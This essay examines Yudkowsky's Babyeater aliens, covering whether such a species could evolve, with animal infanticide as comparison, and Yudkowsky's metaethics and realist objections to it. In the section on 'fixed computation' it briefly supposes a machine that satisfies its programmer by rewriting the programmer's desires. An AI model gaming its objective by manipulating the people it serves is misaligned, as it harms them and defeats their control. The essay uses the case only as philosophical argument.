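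So the two men disagreed mainly about how the resources needed to bring a child to the age of winnowing compared with those needed to raise it from there. Yudkowsky was free to choose this ratio. Carl thought the story's images of the winnowing did not suggest that the children took extremely few resources to produce. He also pointed out that if a tiny body could hold a full-sized mind, it was odd that the adults had not stayed tiny, since 500 tiny, intelligent adults with tools would presumably defeat one intelligent giant. Yudkowsky had suggested to another reader that Babyeater brains might stop working properly above a certain size, which would explain why the adults are not geniuses but not why they are large.

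Yudkowsky also asked why Carl's reasoning did not rule out ant colonies, in which workers raise their sisters instead of their own young. Carl replied that the way ants inherit chromosomes makes a worker more closely related to her sisters than to her own offspring, so helping her mother is in her genetic interest. Another reader pointed out that workers sometimes try to reproduce and that other workers stop them. This encouraged Yudkowsky, who thought that if relatives as close as ants need policing and can manage it, creatures as clever as chimpanzees might manage it by punishing those who fail to punish others.

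The comparison with ants shows that policing can evolve, but ants have an advantage that the Babyeaters lack. Full sisters have a relatedness of three-quarters, so a sacrifice can spread among them even if the ant making it loses nearly three-quarters as much as her sister gains. Policing only has to deal with the conflict that remains. Among unrelated Babyeaters, almost all of the incentive to sacrifice would have to come from punishment.

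Late in the exchange, Yudkowsky argued that "It just didn't" is often a good answer to the question of why evolution failed to make some improvement. This is true because selection can only act on variations that happen to arise. But the same answer could be given for almost any imaginary animal, so it gives no reason to think that this one is likely. Carl also noted that the winnowing must once have been a rare new norm. If one or two determined enforcers could make a tribe eat its children, one or two could presumably make it farm more.

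### What Yudkowsky claimed for the species

Neither man thought that the Babyeaters broke any law of biology. Carl allowed that if the practice had already become universal, parents who fed only their own young could not become common. He wrote that there was "no contradiction, but there is a probabilistic surprise". This agrees with Boyd and Richerson's result that a norm can be stable even if it was unlikely to arise.

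Yudkowsky made only modest claims for his account of how the baby-eating aliens evolved. He admitted that he "wrote the bottom line first" and filled in the explanation afterwards. He told readers that past a certain point, the true cause of what they were reading was that he had wanted baby-eating aliens, and that they should then remember the MST3K Mantra, a television catchphrase about relaxing because it is just a show. He wrote that he was using "the rationalizing part" of his brain when he compared the aliens with ants, and that the comparison only had to be good enough for fiction. For real life, he wrote, he would "have to rethink that from scratch."

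Yudkowsky's 2007 essay had criticised the group selectionists for starting with a beautiful outcome and then looking for a reason why nature would produce it. He did the same with a horrible outcome, but he said openly that he had made up his explanation, while they believed theirs. The essay also makes the fair point that a claim may be true even if it came from "a lunatic on LSD", so the way he invented the Babyeaters does not show that they are impossible.

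Carl thought the species' plausibility mattered if the story was supposed to teach something. He thought a very improbable species was a poor warning about how easily evolution could have produced different values. He suggested extending something common among animals on Earth instead.

### Animals that kill or eat their young

Infanticide is fairly common among animals, and the victim is usually another animal's offspring. A male bear may kill a cub so that its mother stops producing milk and can breed again. The film-maker Werner Herzog gave this explanation for a dead cub that Carlsmith describes in his essay. The lions in Street's example kill for the same reason. Biologists have recorded infanticide by males in many mammal species, mostly social ones in which a few males father most of the young.

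Female mammals also kill infants. In *The evolution of infanticide by females in mammals* (2019), the biologists Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard reviewed the evidence across mammals and found this behaviour more often in species whose females breed in groups and produce many young in intense bursts. Females tend to kill when other infants compete with their own for food, shelter or care, and they sometimes kill the infants of close relatives. The Babyeaters' ancestors bred in groups and had hundreds of young at a time, so on this evidence one would expect some kind of infanticide among them. But one would expect parents to kill their neighbours' children and spare their own, which is the crime that Babyeater tribes punish most severely.

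Parents of some species eat their own young. Carlsmith mentions a mother crab eating her babies. Burying beetles, which raise their larvae on the carcass of a mouse or small bird, offer a closer parallel to the winnowing. A pair often produces more larvae than the carcass can feed, and the parents eat some of them. Producing a surplus and then removing it makes sense when parents cannot predict how many eggs will hatch or how much food there will be. A reader commenting on *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* pointed out something similar in rabbits, which may reabsorb their foetuses under stress.

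These parents act in their own interest, as Yudkowsky told that reader, so their behaviour requires neither group selection nor punishment. They also remove surplus young early. Burying beetles eat their larvae soon after hatching, when the parents have given them little food or care. The Babyeaters wait until the children can talk, which makes sense only if the children have needed almost no food or care until then.

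Acorn woodpeckers are a closer parallel to the shared pen. Several females, often sisters, lay in one nest. A female that has not yet laid will remove eggs already in it, and group members, sometimes including the one that laid them, eat them. The destruction stops once every female has begun to lay, because none can then tell which eggs are her own. The surviving eggs are therefore divided fairly evenly among the females. No bird enforces this as a rule, but it shows that communal breeding can lead to routine destruction of young, even among close relatives.

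One of Yudkowsky's readers wondered why the Babyeater children did not eat each other. With ninety-nine in a hundred about to die, a child that ate its rivals would have a great advantage. Among sand tiger sharks, the largest embryo eats its siblings inside the mother. Nothing in the story prevents Babyeater children from eating each other too, and if they did, the adults would not need to winnow them.

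No known animal combines all the features of the Babyeaters. Eating surplus young, destroying young in a shared nest and policing others' behaviour all occur in nature, but in different lineages and for different reasons. The animals also don't judge what they do as right or wrong, so their behaviour is at most something from which a morality could develop.

### Possible, and how probable

There is a fairly good case that such a species could evolve. Punishing those who fail to punish violators can keep almost any norm in place, selection can alter how readily a species eats its young, and a critic who examined the story closely found it surprising but not contradictory. The case is weakest on how the norm first took hold, because neither the Xenopsychologist nor Boyd and Richerson's model explains why a tribe would settle on it before it was common. But unlikely beginnings do happen, and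 a small tribe might have adopted the practice by accident, under a few violent individuals, and then won its wars for other reasons.

The Babyeaters in particular seem very unlikely to evolve. Parents must be able to recognise their own children and yet never come to feed them separately. Producing children must take so few resources that a tribe with fewer births gains hardly any advantage, and the children must not turn on one another. All this must last long enough for the emotions behind it to become the basis of honour and friendship. No one can reliably estimate the probability of any of these conditions, but each makes the whole less likely.

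Yudkowsky's first step, however, requires only that evolution can produce some intelligent species with abhorrent values, and Carl, who doubted the Babyeaters, was confident that it can. He thought many evolutionary paths probably led to moralities at least as abhorrent, and that these might account for a large share of evolved civilisations. It looked to him like the great majority, though he said it was very hard to be confident. He complained that Yudkowsky could have chosen an example "both more probable AND more abhorrent".

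Yudkowsky twice asked Carl to name one, but Carl's next replies returned to the tribe with 5,000 children. One candidate is an intelligent species descended from mammals that kill their neighbours' infants, which might come to regard this killing as a parent's duty. Its evolution would not require a shared pen, and it would not require group selection because each killer benefits its own young.

Even here, a common behaviour might not become a moral duty. Chimpanzees sometimes kill and eat infants, and the ancestors they share with humans may have done so too, yet people generally regard killing a neighbour's baby as a terrible crime. Once creatures can talk and form alliances, parents whose infants are at risk can unite against the killers, and a rule against killing infants would benefit nearly every parent in the group. But a tribe that unites to protect its own infants could just as well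 unite to kill those of its enemies and consider it a duty, as human armies have sometimes done.

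## Are the Babyeaters wrong, or do they mean something else by "good"? 2008 to 2013

Suppose a species like the Babyeaters did evolve, and a human told one of them that parents should not eat their children. The Babyeater would reply that parents should. Yudkowsky thinks neither would be mistaken, even though they appear to disagree. In his view, eating children is wrong everywhere, including on the Babyeaters' own planet, but the Babyeaters are not mistaken about this because the word that the human translation program renders as "good" refers to something else.

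He had worked out the theory behind this answer the summer before he wrote the story, and he set it out mainly in *The Meaning of Right* (29 July 2008). LessWrong members had been arguing for years about what the theory was when they re-ran the post in 2012. *[SEQ RERUN] The Meaning of Right* describes the post as his "long-awaited theory of meta-ethics".

### A fixed standard

Yudkowsky starts with how people decide what to do. In his example, a train is heading for a child on the tracks, and flipping a switch will stop the train. If it is right to save the child, then it is right to flip the switch, to pull a string that flips the switch, and to press a button that pulls the string. Rightness passes back from an outcome to whatever causes it. Someone can keep asking why each step is right, but the answers eventually end at something people value for its own sake, such as the child's life.

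He does not think that these terminal values reduce to one. Replacing the word "right" with what it stands for would produce an enormous list of questions, such as whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives. Nobody could write the list out, because people use it without being able to inspect it. The list also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind, so anyone's present opinions only approximate it. Slave-owners could therefore be wrong about slavery by their own standard.

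Yudkowsky denies that rightness is an extra ingredient in things, the way electric charge is. He compares it to a remainder in arithmetic. If people could see, without knowing how, what remainder a group of objects leaves when divided by five, a group of 17 would look to them like a group of 2. They would be wrong to think the remainder was a separate physical attribute of the objects, but right that 17 leaves a remainder of 2 and not 3.

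Yudkowsky's claims about aliens also depend on how he understands the word "right." Whether a word like "sexy" applies can depend on whose taste is in question, or the word can refer to one particular taste and apply in the same way whoever is looking. Yudkowsky understands "right" in the second way. He writes that if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, and something other than morality would be controlling his actions.

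The philosopher Toby Ord summarized the theory as the claim that "I should X" means I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), using the example of two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, one calculator works out the sum of 2 and 3, and the other works out what it is about to display. The second calculator can never be wrong, even if it displays 7. Yudkowsky thinks people resemble the first calculator. Someone who wonders what they should do is asking what will keep their friends from harm or make life better, not trying to predict their own decision.

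The distinction mattered to Yudkowsky because he wanted to build machines that did what was right. Suppose a powerful machine's only goal is to give its programmer what the programmer wants, and its score rises with both how much it supplies and how badly the programmer wants it. The machine does best by altering the programmer to crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms. Few people would call that a good outcome, which suggests that wanting something does not make it right.

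Unsatisfied, Ord imagined Mary, who cares only about her own pleasure but would care about everyone's if she heard certain arguments. He asked whether her "should" was about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky answered that it was probably about everyone's, because people who talk about what they should do normally allow for arguments they haven't heard yet. This brings him back quite close to Ord's summary. Yudkowsky also admitted that people might end up with different values depending on the order in which they heard the arguments. If so, the standard may not give a single answer, which makes it less fixed than the calculator comparison suggests.

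### One sentence, two speakers

When a human says "Parents should eat their children," "should" stands for the human list of questions about survival, happiness, freedom and so on. Eating children does very badly on that list, so the sentence is false. It is false of Babyeater parents too, since nothing on the list exempts other species.

When a Babyeater says the corresponding sentence in its own language, the word in place of "should" refers to the Babyeaters' standard. Eating children does extremely well by that standard, so the sentence is true. The two speakers have not contradicted each other, just as a German who says that a *Gift* (poison) can kill is not disagreeing with an English speaker who says that gifts are harmless.

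Readers on LessWrong marked the two meanings with labels such as "babyeater_should" and "akon_should", the latter named after the human captain. One reader pointed out that the two meanings overlap on tolerating reasonable mistakes and cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but not on eating babies. With the labels, each species can state the other's view correctly.

| Speaker | Statement | On Yudkowsky's theory | Effect on the speaker |
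|---|---|---|---|
| Human | "Parents should eat their children" | False | The human tries to stop them |
| Babyeater | The same sentence in its own language | True | The Babyeater eats them |
| Human | "Parents babyeater_should eat their children" | True | None |
| Babyeater | "Parents akon_should spare their children" | True | None |

Yudkowsky applied the theory to the story in the LessWrong comments on *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* (2010). "Morality is about how to save babies, not eat them," he wrote, and he blamed the translation program for using the word "morality" for both species' concerns. With better translation, humans and Babyeaters would agree about what is moral and what is "babyeating". They would also agree that each species cares about only one of the two.

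If this is right, the conclusion that the Babyeaters would never come to share human moral beliefs needs rewording. A Babyeater who mastered English could fairly easily come to hold every moral belief that a well-informed human holds, but it would not be motivated by them. The Xenopsychologist fears that the Babyeaters would exterminate themselves if they came to believe they had done a great wrong. That fear would also make sense only if she meant wrong by their own standard, since learning that the winnowing was wrong by the human standard would not trouble them.

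If Yudkowsky is right, the Babyeaters also can't be cited as an extreme case of moral disagreement, the basis of one of the oldest arguments in metaethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) opens with the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature because one person thinks bad what another thinks good. His argument requires the two people to hold conflicting opinions on the same question, and on Yudkowsky's theory humans and Babyeaters do not.

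### Relativism and realism

Several readers thought Yudkowsky had described moral relativism but refused to call it that. Allan Crossman, commenting in 2008, quoted a definition of relativism as the view that there is no universal standard for assessing an ethical claim. He accepted that an act either meets a given person's standard or does not, but wrote that nothing except the standards themselves shows that one is more correct than another. Ord agreed.

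In the 2010 thread, Yudkowsky answers by separating the cause of an action from its justification. Humans save babies partly because evolution gave them brains that respond to certain reasons. But the justification for saving a baby is that it will live and be happy, which is not a fact about human brains. A relativist who made human psychology part of the justification would have to say that eating babies would be right if humans wanted to. Yudkowsky rejects that conclusion, so he denies being a relativist.

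One commenter replied that the difference was mostly a matter of definition, because other relativists would say "the morality that humans in fact have" where Yudkowsky said "morality". A relativist about species can say that a Babyeater parent does what it should, whereas Yudkowsky says that it does something terrible, but both would expect the same things to happen when humans and Babyeaters met.

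Roko, the reader who started the thread, objected to the word "realism" on similar grounds. Ord had pointed out that many people on LessWrong dismissed moral realism, although 56.3 per cent of philosophers in a survey accepted it or leaned towards it and 27.7 per cent favoured anti-realism. Roko replied that most of those philosophers meant something weak by it, and that the view worth arguing about was "strong moral realism". On this view, all or almost all beings with enough computing power and scientific knowledge would agree on what state the universe ought to be in, and would help to bring it about.

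By that measure, Roko argued, Yudkowsky's theory behaves like anti-realism. It gives no reason to expect aliens to discover the human list of values, and aliens who learned about the list and how humans came by it would not adopt it. Calling the list "true goodness" only makes it sound more authoritative.

Yudkowsky preferred the term "moral cognitivism" to "realism", because "realism" also suggests a mysterious substance that compels every agent to obey. Moral cognitivism is the view that moral statements are true or false. But he rejected the charge that his moral facts were empty. He thought only physical events and logical implications could make a statement true, and that moral facts combined the two. For example, whether a child survived is a physical fact, and whether the child's survival meets the moral standard is a logical one.

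The theory meets a strict definition of moral realism, since the winnowing would fail the human standard whatever anyone thought or felt about it. Human minds do determine which standard the word "right" names. The philosopher Richard Chappell made this point in a 2011 discussion of the theory, saying that Yudkowsky had removed the speaker's desires from the meaning of "right" and put them into the explanation of why the word has that meaning. Chappell did not think this was enough to make morality objective. He thought the theory implied, implausibly, that people could be certain without investigating that their own deepest values were right.

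Yudkowsky could reply that people don't know what their deepest values are. In another post of August 2008, he had imagined Bob, who thinks that abortion is wrong. Bob might have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, or he might unknowingly be giving weight to a religious upbringing that he has since rejected. He could be mistaken for his whole life about what his own standard implies. Yudkowsky's view therefore allows for a lot of moral error, but not the kind that Chappell had in mind, in which the standard itself is wrong.

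### The charge of chauvinism

One commenter in the 2010 thread, komponisto, accepted nearly everything in the theory but thought its critics could fairly ask why humans should do what humans prefer and not what Babyeaters prefer. Komponisto thought the honest answer was "because that's what we prefer". People find this unpalatable, partly because it seems to allow human cultures to trample on one another whenever they decide that their values differ.

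Yudkowsky instead answered that children should live, be happy and have fun. Komponisto replied that this only moved the problem, because Yudkowsky had picked one standard to call "right" out of all those a mind could have, and had done so by looking at human brains and liking what he found.

Yudkowsky had already accepted that the situation was symmetrical. In August 2008 he wrote that humans really are better than the Pebblesorters, because humans care about sentient lives, and that the Pebblesorters are "p-better" than humans, where the "p" marks their own standard. A reader complained that a Pebblesorter could have written the same post with the terms swapped, and a Babyeater could too.

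The symmetry means that Yudkowsky's answer can satisfy only someone who already cares about children's lives, but it does not show that either species is mistaken. He thinks no other kind of answer is possible, because anyone who asks "But is the human standard right?" has to judge by some standard. If they use the human one, the question is like asking why 4 equals 4.

"Chauvinism" is also a slightly misleading word for what he defends. A chauvinist favours their own group, but the human standard, as Yudkowsky describes it, gives a Babyeater child's pain the same weight as a human child's. It comes from humans but isn't for their benefit. The Babyeaters, following their own standard, sacrifice most of the Babyeaters who are ever born.

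Another reader asked whether, if babyeating would have been wrong even in a world where humans had evolved to do it, it was a stupendous coincidence that humans evolved to care about what is right. Somebody answered that baby-eating humans would have used the word "right" for babyeating, which removes the coincidence. But any species that investigates will find that its own word names its own standard, so finding this gives it no reassurance that its standard is the better one.

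### Spaniards and treaties

Other readers thought Yudkowsky had misdescribed how people use moral words. One of them rewrote his comment with Spaniards in place of Babyeaters. In the parody, morality is about protecting freedoms, and with better translation the Spaniards would agree about that, while "we" would agree with them about "familydutyhonoring". This is absurd because the Spanish word *ética* means "ethics". Spaniards who rank family duty above freedom have a different opinion about ethics, and the reader saw no reason to treat the Babyeaters differently. Someone else wrote a version in which a defender of slavery says the same thing about abolitionists.

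Yudkowsky treated the cases differently because humans are so alike. He thought that two humans who argue about abortion or slavery probably have nearly the same standard and disagree about what it implies. In 2008 he wrote that even a psychopath would share a moral framework with other people if, once fully informed, he would choose to take a pill that cured him. Telling another human that there was nothing to argue about would be an extreme step. In the 2010 discussion he added that people owe one another the courtesy of assuming they are discussing the same thing.

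This reply depends on the empirical claim that humans would agree after enough learning and argument, which several of his readers had already disputed. If some humans would still differ, then on his theory they were never disagreeing, even if they had debated in one language all their lives. Chappell thought this was a mistake about the concept of morality, because two people can be stubbornly opposed about abortion, with nothing left to learn that would change either one's mind, and still be disagreeing about whether it is wrong.

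The theory also gives no clear answer about species that are nearly human. One commenter had invented winged aliens called the Zaee for a role-playing game. They are mostly like humans, but they think it dreadful for a mother to keep raising her child once it is ready to fly, so she gives it to a friend or swaps it with another parent. They do not apply this rule to human children, who can't fly. The commenter asked whether the Zaee were interested in morality or in something that merely overlapped with it. Yudkowsky's theory seems to require a sharp line between the Spaniards and the Babyeaters, but it is hard to say which side the Zaee fall on.

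Another puzzle was what "should" means when the two species discuss what to do together. Suppose a human tells a Babyeater, "We should sign a treaty banning antimatter weapons." If "should" refers to the human standard, the human has told the Babyeater something about human values that it has no reason to act on. Yet the sentence seems like a sensible thing to say to a Babyeater.

One reader suggested that the human say "Let us sign this treaty" instead. Each side would then sign for its own reason, the humans because it was right and the Babyeaters because it was the babyeating thing to do. The commenter who had raised the puzzle agreed that the sentence meant this, but thought "should" was the natural English word for it. If so, English speakers do not reserve "should" for the human standard.

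A third participant proposed that "should" has more than one sense. In the treaty sentence, it refers to what is rational given each party's aims, so the sentence can be true and interesting to both sides. This seems the best answer, since people often use the word this way, as when they tell a chess opponent which move they should have made. The participant noted that this answer commits Yudkowsky to saying that an agent can be morally required to do something it has no rational reason to do. Yudkowsky had in effect already accepted this, but a Kantian would not.

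### Moral Twin Earth

Chappell's objection resembles an argument that the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made in "New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth" (1991). They were replying to naturalists who thought that a moral word refers to whatever natural property governs people's use of it. Yudkowsky's theory is similar enough for the argument to apply.

The name comes from a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. On Twin Earth, a liquid that looks and tastes like water fills the lakes but is chemically different. When the inhabitants say "water", they are talking about that liquid, so a visitor from Earth who says "This isn't water" is not contradicting them. Most people stop seeing a dispute once they understand the chemistry.

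Horgan and Timmons imagined a planet whose inhabitants use "good" and "right" much as we do, to assess conduct and decide how to act. But they feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily, so their use of "right" follows a theory based on duties, whereas ours, the two philosophers supposed, follows one based on consequences. A naturalist of the kind Horgan and Timmons opposed has to say that the two peoples mean different things by "right", just as they would mean different things by "water" if the word referred to a different liquid on each planet. Horgan and Timmons thought that most people would say instead that the two peoples mean the same thing by "right" and have different beliefs about it.

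The characters in Yudkowsky's own story behave as Horgan and Timmons would expect. The Babyeaters send the humans a long argument for eating children, which would be pointless if they thought the humans were discussing another subject, and Akon composes a reply in his head. Watts's readers argued about whether the Babyeaters were wrong, and hardly any of them first suspected a faulty translation.

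Yudkowsky can explain this reaction without giving up his theory. People have only ever had moral arguments with other humans, who on his view usually shared their standard. They would naturally argue with aliens as if the aliens shared it too, even when they did not. He can also point out that the two species do have a conflict, because they want incompatible things to happen to the children. Two people who want the same seat also have a conflict, though they may agree about every fact.

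A rival explanation, at least as good, is that people may translate a foreign word as "good" because of how its speakers use it. Babyeaters use their word to praise, to blame, to teach the young and to decide what to do, and they feel bound by it even when obeying is painful. This would explain why the translation program chose "good" and why the treaty sentence sounds natural. It also fits weaker cases. Few people feel that a paperclip machine disagrees with them about morality, presumably because it has no practice of praise, blame or conscience.

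Yudkowsky gave the Babyeaters all these features so that readers would recognise their code as a morality, as Watts did. But if morality is about how to save babies, the Babyeaters do not have one. Yudkowsky can avoid a contradiction by using "morality" in two senses, to mean either any code that plays a certain part in a society or the standard that humans care about. The first sense is common enough, and Horgan and Timmons's argument supports it.

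So Moral Twin Earth damages Yudkowsky's claim to mean by "right" what everyone else means, but not his prediction about the aliens. If humans and Babyeaters share one concept of the good and hold opposite beliefs about it, their disagreement would be real and at least one side might be wrong, but there may still be no argument that would change either side's mind.

### The facts in the story

In 2019, a reader asked on LessWrong where the story's mind-independent moral facts were, and suspected that its message was some kind of nihilism. The main answer described ethics as a rule for ranking everything that could happen from best to worst. Many such rules are possible, since even three outcomes can be ranked in six ways. Humans follow one rule, Babyeaters another and the Super Happy People a third, and each finds the others monstrous. If "moral" names the human rule, it is an objective fact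 that the Babyeaters' rule is not the moral one.

Someone asked in reply whether Yudkowsky, when he calls one standard "morality", can be recognising something that was already true of it, or is only deciding how to use a word. Another participant asked how anyone would know if they had found the one true ranking.

On Yudkowsky's theory, one of the story's mind-independent facts is that the winnowing is wrong, and a Babyeater could verify it as easily as a human could. The story contains no fact that favours the human standard over the Babyeaters' without assuming either, because Yudkowsky does not believe such facts exist, though the reader was probably looking for one.

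## Moral realists' replies and the charge that the story assumes its conclusion

A moral realist believes that some facts count against eating children, whatever standard anyone holds. The events of the story can't refute this, because Yudkowsky made them up. The fifth step of his argument is that the Babyeaters would keep the winnowing however much they learned and however long they thought. A realist who expects informed minds to agree about morality denies that any species would do this. The charge against the story is that Yudkowsky assumes the disputed point by writing his aliens that way.

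Another writer could have had the Babyeaters take up moral philosophy a century after their last war, conclude that their children's pleas had been good reasons all along, and start limiting births. Those aliens would be as easy to imagine as Yudkowsky's, and neither story would show what a real species would do.

The story also contains less evidence about reflection than people tend to remember. The Babyeaters still eat their children long after they could have stopped, and Carlsmith reasonably describes the practice as one they endorse on reflection. But a species' views so far don't establish what it would think if it went on learning and arguing without limit. Human societies defended slavery for centuries, and some of its defenders were excellent philosophers. The claim that the Babyeaters would never change rests on the crew's opinions and what Yudkowsky told his readers.

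### Who has made the charge

Hardly any philosophers who defend moral realism seem to have written about the story. Richard Chappell discussed the Babyeaters in comments on LessWrong in 2011, but he objected to Yudkowsky's theory of what "right" means, not to his use of fiction.

The post *Three Worlds Collide assumes calibration is solved* comes closest to the charge, though it does not argue for realism. It points out that everyone in the story acts as if the three species understood one another. Nobody on the ship can tell whether they do, and if they don't, some or all of the apparent conflict between their values may be a misunderstanding. The post suggests a test in which each species restates another's position in its own words and the species being described rates the restatement. The Babyeaters might then answer that the humans had missed the main point.

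A reader replied that this was a refusal to engage with the premise, like responding to the trolley problem by asking whether the trolley has brakes. The reader also argued that there is little reason to doubt the ship's translator because it is essentially a superintelligent AI. This second argument is mistaken, because *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* is set in a future where AI never worked, and the translator's reliability estimate for its first translation is 70 per cent.

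The comparison with the trolley problem is fair if the story is about what humans should do about aliens whose values they can't change. The conflict is then a premise, like the trolley's missing brakes. But the Babyeaters can't be used to prove that evolved minds would go on disagreeing, because the story assumes that they would.

Readers disagree about what the story's premise is. In the discussion under *What do the baby eaters tell us about ethics*, one reader disliked what he saw as a universal morality that Yudkowsky had imposed on the story, under which everyone must make others conform to their own norms. Another replied that the premise was that there are no universal values. If the second reader is right, the story assumes the absence of universal values and therefore cannot establish it.

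### Fictional evidence

In an October 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky had warned against learning about the world from stories. He wrote that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They knew these were fiction, and some saw no harm in using them as a starting point, reasoning that a science fiction writer has already done some thinking about the future.

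A summary from the LessWrong wiki, reposted by MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, explains the problem with generalizing from fiction. Writers invent and select events to suit a story, so the events are not a representative sample of anything. For example, films about murderous robots are evidence of what sells cinema tickets rather than of how real robots would behave.

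By this standard, the Babyeaters are no evidence about how often evolved species share a morality. Yudkowsky could hardly disagree, since he has admitted that he wanted baby-eating aliens first and explained them afterwards. He says in the introduction to *Three Worlds Collide* that he wrote it to "illustrate" some points, which a story can do without being evidence for them. Akon is entitled to generalise from the two alien species he has met, but a reader who draws the same conclusion is generalising from fiction.

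Someone might instead use the story to show that a species like this is possible. This works for some kinds of possibility, since a detailed description in which careful readers find no contradiction gives some reason to think there isn't one. But a novelist could write a convincing scene in which a mathematician discovers the largest prime number, and most readers would notice nothing wrong, although Euclid proved that there is no such number. If Kantians are right that valuing the winnowing involves a contradiction, it might be just as well hidden. Readers of the story can reasonably ask Kantians to identify the contradiction, but failing to do so would not prove the Kantians wrong.

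The story is best at making a position vivid. Many people who accept in the abstract that another species might have different values still imagine aliens who are a little colder or more warlike than themselves. The Babyeaters show what the position implies, including a conversation in which the other side is sincere, well informed and immovable. They also help pose conditional questions, such as what a realist would have to say if a species like this existed. The charge of assuming the conclusion does not apply to such questions, because asking them does not require claiming that the species exists. Realists have several possible answers, although most were developed without the Babyeaters in mind.

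### Whether time would close the gap

One commenter in the 2010 LessWrong discussion of strong moral realism thought the Babyeaters had ordinary morality with large gaps left by accidents of their history, not a different morality, and that the gaps would probably close in time. The commenter reasoned that aliens with no interest in morality should have been much harder to talk to than the Babyeaters were, and that the Babyeaters' past suggested they were converging on the same morality as everyone else by a different route.

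Another commenter answered that the story makes clear that the two species would never converge on the subject of eating babies. That is surely what Yudkowsky intended, but it doesn't answer a realist, because the species fail to converge only by his stipulation. Here someone has actually used that stipulation to settle the argument.

The first commenter could have found some support in the story. The Babyeaters have already given up exterminating whole peoples, and the winnowing stopped serving its original purpose long ago. Most historians would not be surprised to see a painful custom like this fade in a human society.

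But the Babyeaters already have the knowledge that one would expect to change their minds. The realist can always reply that they need more time. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who defended moral realism, made a similar argument about humans at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He wrote that belief in gods had held back moral reasoning, that many people had only recently begun to think about ethics without religion, and that it was too early to say whether they would come to agree.

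For humans this is a sensible reason to wait and see, but it is less helpful for the Babyeaters, whose history ends with the story. A prediction with no time limit is also very hard to refute, and so is Yudkowsky's opposite prediction that they would never change.

### Whether they are simply mistaken

A realist can avoid making predictions by saying that the Babyeaters are wrong and may always be wrong. Chappell took roughly this position in 2011, when a defender of Yudkowsky asked him why baby-eating aliens in another universe should have a veto over human moral intuitions. He replied that they had no veto, because he could say it was unreasonable of them to want to eat babies for its own sake. He thought there was no reason to want this, and probably a reason not to.

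He claimed that an agent could share the concepts of "ought" and "reason" with humans, know every ordinary fact about its own desires and theirs, and still be wrong about what it had reason to do. He also denied that he was predicting anything. He thought it obviously false that all agents would eventually adopt human values, and thought some intelligent agents might not even have those two concepts.

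Several people asked what the word "unreasonable" added. One of them imagined a machine whose goal was to write the first thousand Fibonacci numbers on the Moon, leaving out the 137th. If someone told the machine that the omission was arbitrary, it would ignore the criticism, because listening would not get any numbers written. The machine is not irrational by its own standards, so the critic asked what fault Chappell found in it. Chappell replied that he meant "irrational" in the ordinary sense, a criticism close to "foolish" or "crazy" that nobody can define in other terms.

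Another critic said Chappell could mean one of two things by calling the Babyeaters unreasonable. If he meant that they would bargain badly or fail to achieve their own goals, he needed evidence. If he meant only that they did not share human moral standards, the claim was true by definition. Chappell rejected both readings. He said he was making a substantive claim about what is reasonable, which neither observation nor a dictionary could settle.

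This position is consistent, and the story cannot refute it, because an alien's disagreement does not make a claim of fact false. Terence Cuneo, another realist, gives a reason to think such facts are less peculiar than they sound. In *The Normative Web* (2007), he argues that if there are no moral facts, there are also no facts about what anyone should believe. Most people don't accept the second claim, so he thinks they should not accept the first.

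Cuneo's argument applies to the Babyeaters because they respect evidence and think that everyone should. They revised their treatment of heretics because of what they learned about reasonable belief. On Cuneo's view, they already accept one kind of fact about what a mind ought to do, regardless of what it wants. An anti-realist can answer that the Babyeaters respect evidence because ignoring it would interfere with their plans, including their plans to eat babies. Even if Cuneo is right that there are moral facts, he has not shown what they are, so a Babyeater could accept his argument and remain certain that eating babies is right.

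This problem extends beyond the Babyeaters. If nothing in a Babyeater's experience or reasoning would reveal its mistake, the same may be true of humans. Chappell can say that the Babyeaters are wrong, but a Babyeater philosopher with the same theory can say so of Chappell with equal confidence, and neither has a method for finding out who is right.

### Whether realism requires agreement

Philosophers disagree about whether a moral realist can accept a permanent disagreement like this one. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, defines the Convergence Thesis as the claim that moral realism is false if there are fundamental moral disagreements. A disagreement is fundamental if it would survive even if everyone involved were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about all the non-moral facts. Despite its name, the thesis does not predict that minds will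 converge.

Hassan lists many philosophers who have argued for the thesis, including opponents of realism such as J. L. Mackie and defenders such as Parfit. He cites Sarah McGrath as someone who denies it. He thinks a single disagreement would not refute realism. If fully informed people differed only over whether to give 20 or 30 per cent of their salaries to charity, a realist would have little to worry about. The Babyeaters' disagreement with humans is also a single case, but it concerns the most important thing in the Babyeaters' lives.

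In the discussion under *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, Toby Ord sided with McGrath. He said that strong moral realism, the view that nearly all capable minds would agree on morality, was a claim about alien biology or sociology, not philosophy. Very intelligent beings might refuse to believe any given philosophical or mathematical claim, even a true one. He thought strong moral realism was false, though he would not have been surprised by considerable agreement among very different beings. Roko replied that a philosophical claim had little value if intelligent agents across the universe would not largely agree on it.

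Ord is right that there could be moral facts which clever aliens never came to believe. But realists usually also claim that people *know* some of these facts, and disagreement can cast doubt on that claim. If two competent accountants add up the same column and get different totals, there is still a correct total, but neither should feel sure of having found it.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit claims that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He accepts that if this were false, it would be hard to keep believing that we can recognise truths about what matters, because we would have to suppose that we had an ability that others who were equally well placed lacked. A species of fully informed and undistorted Babyeaters would therefore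 have troubled him a great deal.

Parfit could have denied that Yudkowsky's Babyeaters meet his conditions, and the story gives him good grounds. Babyeaters form their opinions under threat of punishment, and their ancestors killed everyone on the losing side of the last war, so their opinions are poor evidence of what free and careful reflection leads to.

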